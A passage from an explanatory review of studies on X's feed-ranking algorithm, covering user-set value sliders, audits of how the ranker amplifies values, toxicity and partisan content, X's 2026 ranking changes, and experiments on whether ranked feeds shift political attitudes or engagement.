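If a user sets caring to 1, wealth to −0.5 and everything else to 0, a post rated 4 for caring and 0 for wealth scores 4. A post rated 2 for caring and 6 for wealth scores 2 − 3 = −1 and moves down the feed. Twitter's own formula is also a weighted sum, but here the user sets the weights, and they apply to what a post expresses instead of how people will react to it. When two posts tie, the system keeps them in X's original engagement-based order.

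To check the ratings, the researchers compared GPT-4o's with those of human annotators on 4,562 posts. On average, GPT-4o's ratings differed from the human consensus by 0.95 points, while a single annotator's differed from the consensus of the other annotators by 1.07 points.

They then ran two preregistered experiments on US users' own X feeds. In the first, 141 people completed a questionnaire about their values. Participants then saw pairs of unlabelled feeds, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they had rated highly, and chose the feed they thought contained more of that value. They were right in 76 per cent of trials, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They recognised caring 90 per cent of the time but did no better than chance with "respect", which the researchers define as avoiding upsetting or harming other people.

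In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who changed only one slider could later recognise their feed 73 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for those who changed more than one. Among the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, the settings correlated moderately with the values they had reported in the questionnaire, at 0.39 on average.

The feeds these 47 people built had almost nothing in common with X's ordering. The average rank correlation was 0.06, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. X's own ranking was strongest in pleasure and novelty, while the users' settings added most to values concerned with other people's welfare. (In a larger study of 715 US users, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, examine how the values in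 posts relate to their amplification.)

Sliders let users decide how their feeds are ranked, so a user who wants less hostility can ask for more tolerance. They also let a user shut out every competing outlook. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far anyone can move a value from its usual level in the population, which would give part of the decision back to whoever sets the limit.

Participants in their experiments could usually tell which feed followed their values, but the researchers did not test whether participants were more satisfied with that feed or would still choose it after a week of use.

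## What later experiments on X add

### Users' values and X's ranking

Some of the researchers who built the value sliders used the same 19 values to study how X ranks posts. In September and October 2024, Epstein and colleagues asked 715 active US users how much each value mattered to them. A browser extension collected posts from each person's ranked and chronological feeds, and a language model rated the values that each post expressed. The researchers estimated which values made X more likely to promote a post from an account the person followed. Leaving out posts from accounts the person didn't follow let them study scoring alone, which the audit could not do.

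X promoted posts that expressed rule-following, tradition and concern for the security of society, and demoted posts that expressed caring, dependability and concern for nature. The researchers used rank correlations to compare these effects with how each user ranked the same values. Posts from the accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with a correlation of 0.30 on average, but the values that X amplified correlated slightly negatively with users' own, at −0.15.

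The correlation was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans, and a preregistered repeat of the study found −0.20 for Democrats and +0.04 for Republicans. The negative correlation for Democrats therefore looks reliable, though weak, while the ranking was close to neutral for Republicans. Users of both parties thought the ranking suited their values better than it did.

The audit asked users about single tweets, while Epstein and colleagues asked participants what mattered to them in life and did not have them judge the posts. Someone who puts caring first may still enjoy a cruel joke, and someone who puts tradition last may want to know what traditionalists are saying, so a clash of values does not show that the user would reject the post. Answers about general values, though, probably depend less on a passing mood than a yes or no to the tweet on the screen. Users in the audit slightly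 preferred the ranked tweets overall, but the ranking could still lean away from their values if people enjoy posts that have little to do with what they care about most.

To find out why X's ranking leaned this way, the researchers recorded what participants did on X over the next 24 hours. They then compared the values expressed in the posts participants reacted to with the values they had reported.

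| Behaviour | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People liked and reposted posts that fitted their values, but often replied to posts that did not. Only 6.8 per cent of these reactions were replies, though under the weights Twitter published in 2023 a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which a Democrat replies to an infuriating post, X's ranker counts the reply as a sign of interest and shows them more such posts, and they reply to those too.

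The evidence for this loop is thin. The researchers had value ratings for 961 reactions by 149 people, so if 6.8 per cent of those reactions were replies, the comparison rests on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say researchers still need to test the mechanism causally. Epstein told 404 Media (*X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds*, 2026) that he did not know why Democrats fared worse. X may carry more right-wing posts, or Democrats may be more inclined to argue with posts they dislike.

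The table is also evidence against rejecting revealed preference entirely, since likes and reposts were reasonable guides to people's values. Milli, Belli and Hardt's 2020 model had likewise ranked retweets above replies. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article from the university institute that helped fund the study, overstates the result when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That may be true of Democrats' replies, but most reactions were not replies.

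### An audit by AI agents

In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) replaced human participants with 1,120 accounts run by the language model GPT-4o. Each account had one of 14 personas, which combined a political outlook with traits such as age and education. From 5 to 28 November 2024, just after the US presidential election, the accounts browsed both of X's feeds several times a day. For each post, the model decided whether its persona would like it, follow the author, read the replies or move on.

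Toxic posts made up 3.9 per cent of the chronological feed and about 5.4 per cent of the ranked one, an increase of 39 per cent. The share of posts that set social groups against each other was also higher in the ranked feed, at about 18.5 per cent compared with 14 per cent. Right-leaning posts were 23 per cent more common in the ranked feed, while the share of left-leaning posts did not differ significantly. These results agree with the audit's finding that Twitter's ranking amplified anger and hostility, although software judged the posts here and readers judged them in the audit.

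Left-leaning accounts saw 80 per cent more toxic posts in the ranked feed, while right-leaning accounts saw no significant increase. This resembles the party difference that Epstein and colleagues found, but the agents running these accounts could not reply to posts, so their own replies cannot have caused the difference. X may have predicted their reactions from those of similar human users, or from other signals, such as which replies the agents opened.

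GPT-4o may not behave like the people it imitates. The researchers also told it to interact with at least one in every five posts, and all the accounts were new. Each account used both feeds, so the comparison between feeds is sound for these accounts, but the exact percentages may not apply to people who have used X for years.

### What X changed in 2026

X has since rebuilt its ranker. On 20 January 2026 it published the code of a new version, which uses the same type of neural network as Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, according to CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026). The new version still ranks posts by engagement. PPC Land describes a weighted sum like the one from 2023, but with 15 predicted reactions, including blocks and mutes, instead of ten.

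On 13 July Nikita Bier, who ran product development at X, announced that the platform would show people's posts more often to "mutuals", the people they follow who also follow them. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) quotes him explaining that the ranker had lacked information about mutuals, which had made the replies under a post feel like a "battleground" with strangers.

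In August X published its current weights. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, relays Business Insider's reading of the code, in which copying a post's link counts for about 20 points, a reply or quote for 5, following the author for 4, a repost for 1 and a like for 0.5. A reply is therefore worth ten likes, down from 27 in 2023.

Epstein and colleagues' paper appeared on 17 August. X did not answer 404 Media's request for comment, but Bier, by then its former head of product, confirmed in a post that X had once favoured replies and added, "This is no longer true." He wrote that predicting replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait" in the feed, and that the company had known angry replies brought people more of it. He also wrote that in July X had given the reply prediction a "15x boost" for posts by friends, and that this had cut ragebait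 by an order of magnitude.

The earlier example of a friend's new job and a stranger's insult shows how such a boost could work. With the August weights for likes and replies, the friend's post scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 and the insult scores 0.025 + 0.25 = 0.275, so the insult still ranks first. If the boost multiplies the friend's reply term by 15, the friend's post scores 0.10 + 0.75 = 0.85 and ranks first instead. The boost does not lower the insult's score, so it helps only when friends have posted something that can rank above the insult.

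Bier's account is better evidence for the role of replies than the 65 or so in the study, because he had seen the system from inside. His claim about the size of the improvement is harder to assess, because he did not explain how X had measured ragebait. The published code does not settle this either. In *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers told Engadget that January's release did not offer the transparency they needed to understand how X works. Morosini and colleagues similarly say that outsiders cannot verify what the code does in practice without the trained model and the data it runs on.

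Musk announced two more changes to the ranking in October. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* presents them as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies.

Both studies of the ranked feed used data from autumn 2024, before any of these changes. The finding that X steers Democrats towards posts that clash with their values is the most likely to be out of date, because X has changed the part of the ranker that probably caused most of this effect. The amounts of toxic and hostile content may also have changed. The difference between replies and reposts is more likely to have lasted, since it reflects how people use them.

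### Whether the feed changes attitudes

The audit did not assign people to different feeds, so it could not show whether a feed changes what people think weeks later. Guess and colleagues ran an experiment that could, with Meta's cooperation, during the 2020 US election (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, 2023). They moved some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. These users saw a different mix of political posts and used the platforms less, but the researchers detected no change in their political attitudes or polarization.

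Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, point out that such a test could miss an effect that had already happened. If a ranked feed leads people to follow new accounts, they will keep seeing those accounts after the ranking is switched off. The researchers therefore tested the effects of switching the ranking on as well as off, on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. They paid US users to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked or the chronological feed, assigned at random, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 1,206 of them had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked feed.

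The table gives the effect of each switch, in SD, compared with people who stayed on the feed they already used.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
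| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dissatisfaction with life | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Only the first four effects of turning on the ranking were statistically significant. Of those who switched to the ranked feed, 25 per cent thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological one. Most of the change was among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

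Gauthier and colleagues attribute the lack of an effect from switching the ranking off to whom people followed. A small sample does not explain it, since the group that switched the ranking off was three times the size of the group that switched it on. Among users who had started on the chronological feed, 12 per cent of those who switched to the ranked one followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8 per cent of those who did not switch. The chronological feeds of those who switched also contained 60 per cent more posts by conservative accounts. Users who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one largely kept the accounts they already followed.

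Gauthier and colleagues provide experimental evidence that ranking can change whom people follow within seven weeks, so the audit's comparison with its baseline probably missed part of ranking's effect. The experiment also confirms one of the audit's side findings, that the ranked feed contains a smaller share of posts from news organisations. They wrote 27 per cent of the posts in the chronological feed and 11 per cent of those in the ranked one.

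Switching the algorithm on and switching it off may also have had different effects because the people in the two groups differed. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in hard news, and they may have reacted differently for reasons nobody measured. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other and the results held, but they concede that this cannot rule out differences in personality, such as a stronger wish for control.

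Independent researchers who commented for Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) praised the study's design but were wary of generalising from its results. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argued that X's ranker was promoting whatever drew attention, which happened to be conservative content in that place and period, and that the change in views could be a by-product. He suggested that the same kind of ranking might favour the left elsewhere. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán noted that X keeps changing its algorithm, so the results could be different today. Gauthier and colleagues accept both limits in their paper, but add that the effects may depend on the preferences of a platform's owner.

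### Hostile posts and feelings towards the other side

Gauthier and colleagues found that seven weeks on the ranked feed had no detectable effect on affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Of their results, this one bears most directly on the audit, in which ranked tweets made users feel worse about their political opponents.

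A third experiment on X did change how people felt about the other party. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 1,256 users during the 2024 presidential campaign. For ten days, a browser extension moved posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes up or down in users' ranked feeds. Users who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the other party, and users who saw more felt colder, each by a little over two points on a scale from 0 to 100.

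These results are compatible, because the two experiments changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues altered the number of hostile posts and left most of the feed alone. Gauthier and colleagues swapped one whole feed for another, which changed the amount of news, entertainment and activism as well as hostility. By the audit's count, Twitter's ranking added only about one hostile tweet in 30. An increase that small might have too little effect to detect after seven weeks, or something else in the ranked feed might offset it. Gauthier and colleagues add that feelings about parties change more slowly than views on current events.

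The audit measured only immediate reactions, which may fade by the next morning. It shows that Twitter's ranking selected tweets that made people feel worse about the other side as they read. Piccardi and colleagues show that enough hostile posts can have an effect over days. Neither study shows that ordinary use of X's ranking makes people more polarized, and the one experiment that tested this directly on X found no such effect.

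### What calmer feeds cost, and whether users gain

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide toxic content on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Users who saw less of it spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, so the platforms would have earned less from them. Their own posts were also less toxic.

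These users may not have been worse off for spending less time on the platform. In a separate survey experiment, the same researchers found that toxicity made people curious, and that more engaging content did not necessarily leave them better off. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model of impulsive scrolling. The field experiment may also overstate how much user time a platform would lose, because an extension can only hide some of the posts the platform has chosen, while the platform itself could look for calmer posts that users want just as much.

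Gauthier and colleagues' experiment also compared engagement with welfare. Switching to the ranked feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations but had no significant effect on life satisfaction. That measure is broad, and a feed could improve or spoil someone's evenings without changing how satisfied they say they are with their life. But if the extra engagement had brought large benefits, some sign of them might have appeared after seven weeks.

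Recent figures for X suggest that reducing hostility may not reduce engagement. Spider's Web's *Użytkownicy X angażują się coraz mocniej* (2026) reports an analysis by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that helped finance Musk's purchase of Twitter. It found that average time on X in the United States has risen by almost 40 per cent, starting around July, when X began to favour friends' posts. If Bier is right that ragebait fell sharply at the same time, its decline has not driven users away. But the analyst, Moses Sternstein, could not explain the rise. He found that neither the football World Cup, geopolitical tension nor the US elections accounted for it alone, and he did not rule out a fault in the data.

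Ranking by users' values might serve them better than ranking by replies, but it could also create echo chambers. When 404 Media asked Epstein about this risk, he called a feed in which everything matches the user's values "a very scary and dark reality". He said he had no data, but guessed that many people would choose to see a diverse range of posts if they stopped to think about it. The audit gives some reason to doubt this, at least for politics, because the tweets its participants said they wanted included a smaller share from the other side than either of Twitter's timelines did. His co-author Michael Bernstein told Stanford HAI that feeds should neither favour confrontation nor show people only what they agree with. The researchers suggest promoting posts that express values shared across political divides, which would require a platform to give some weight to aims other than the user's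 preferences.
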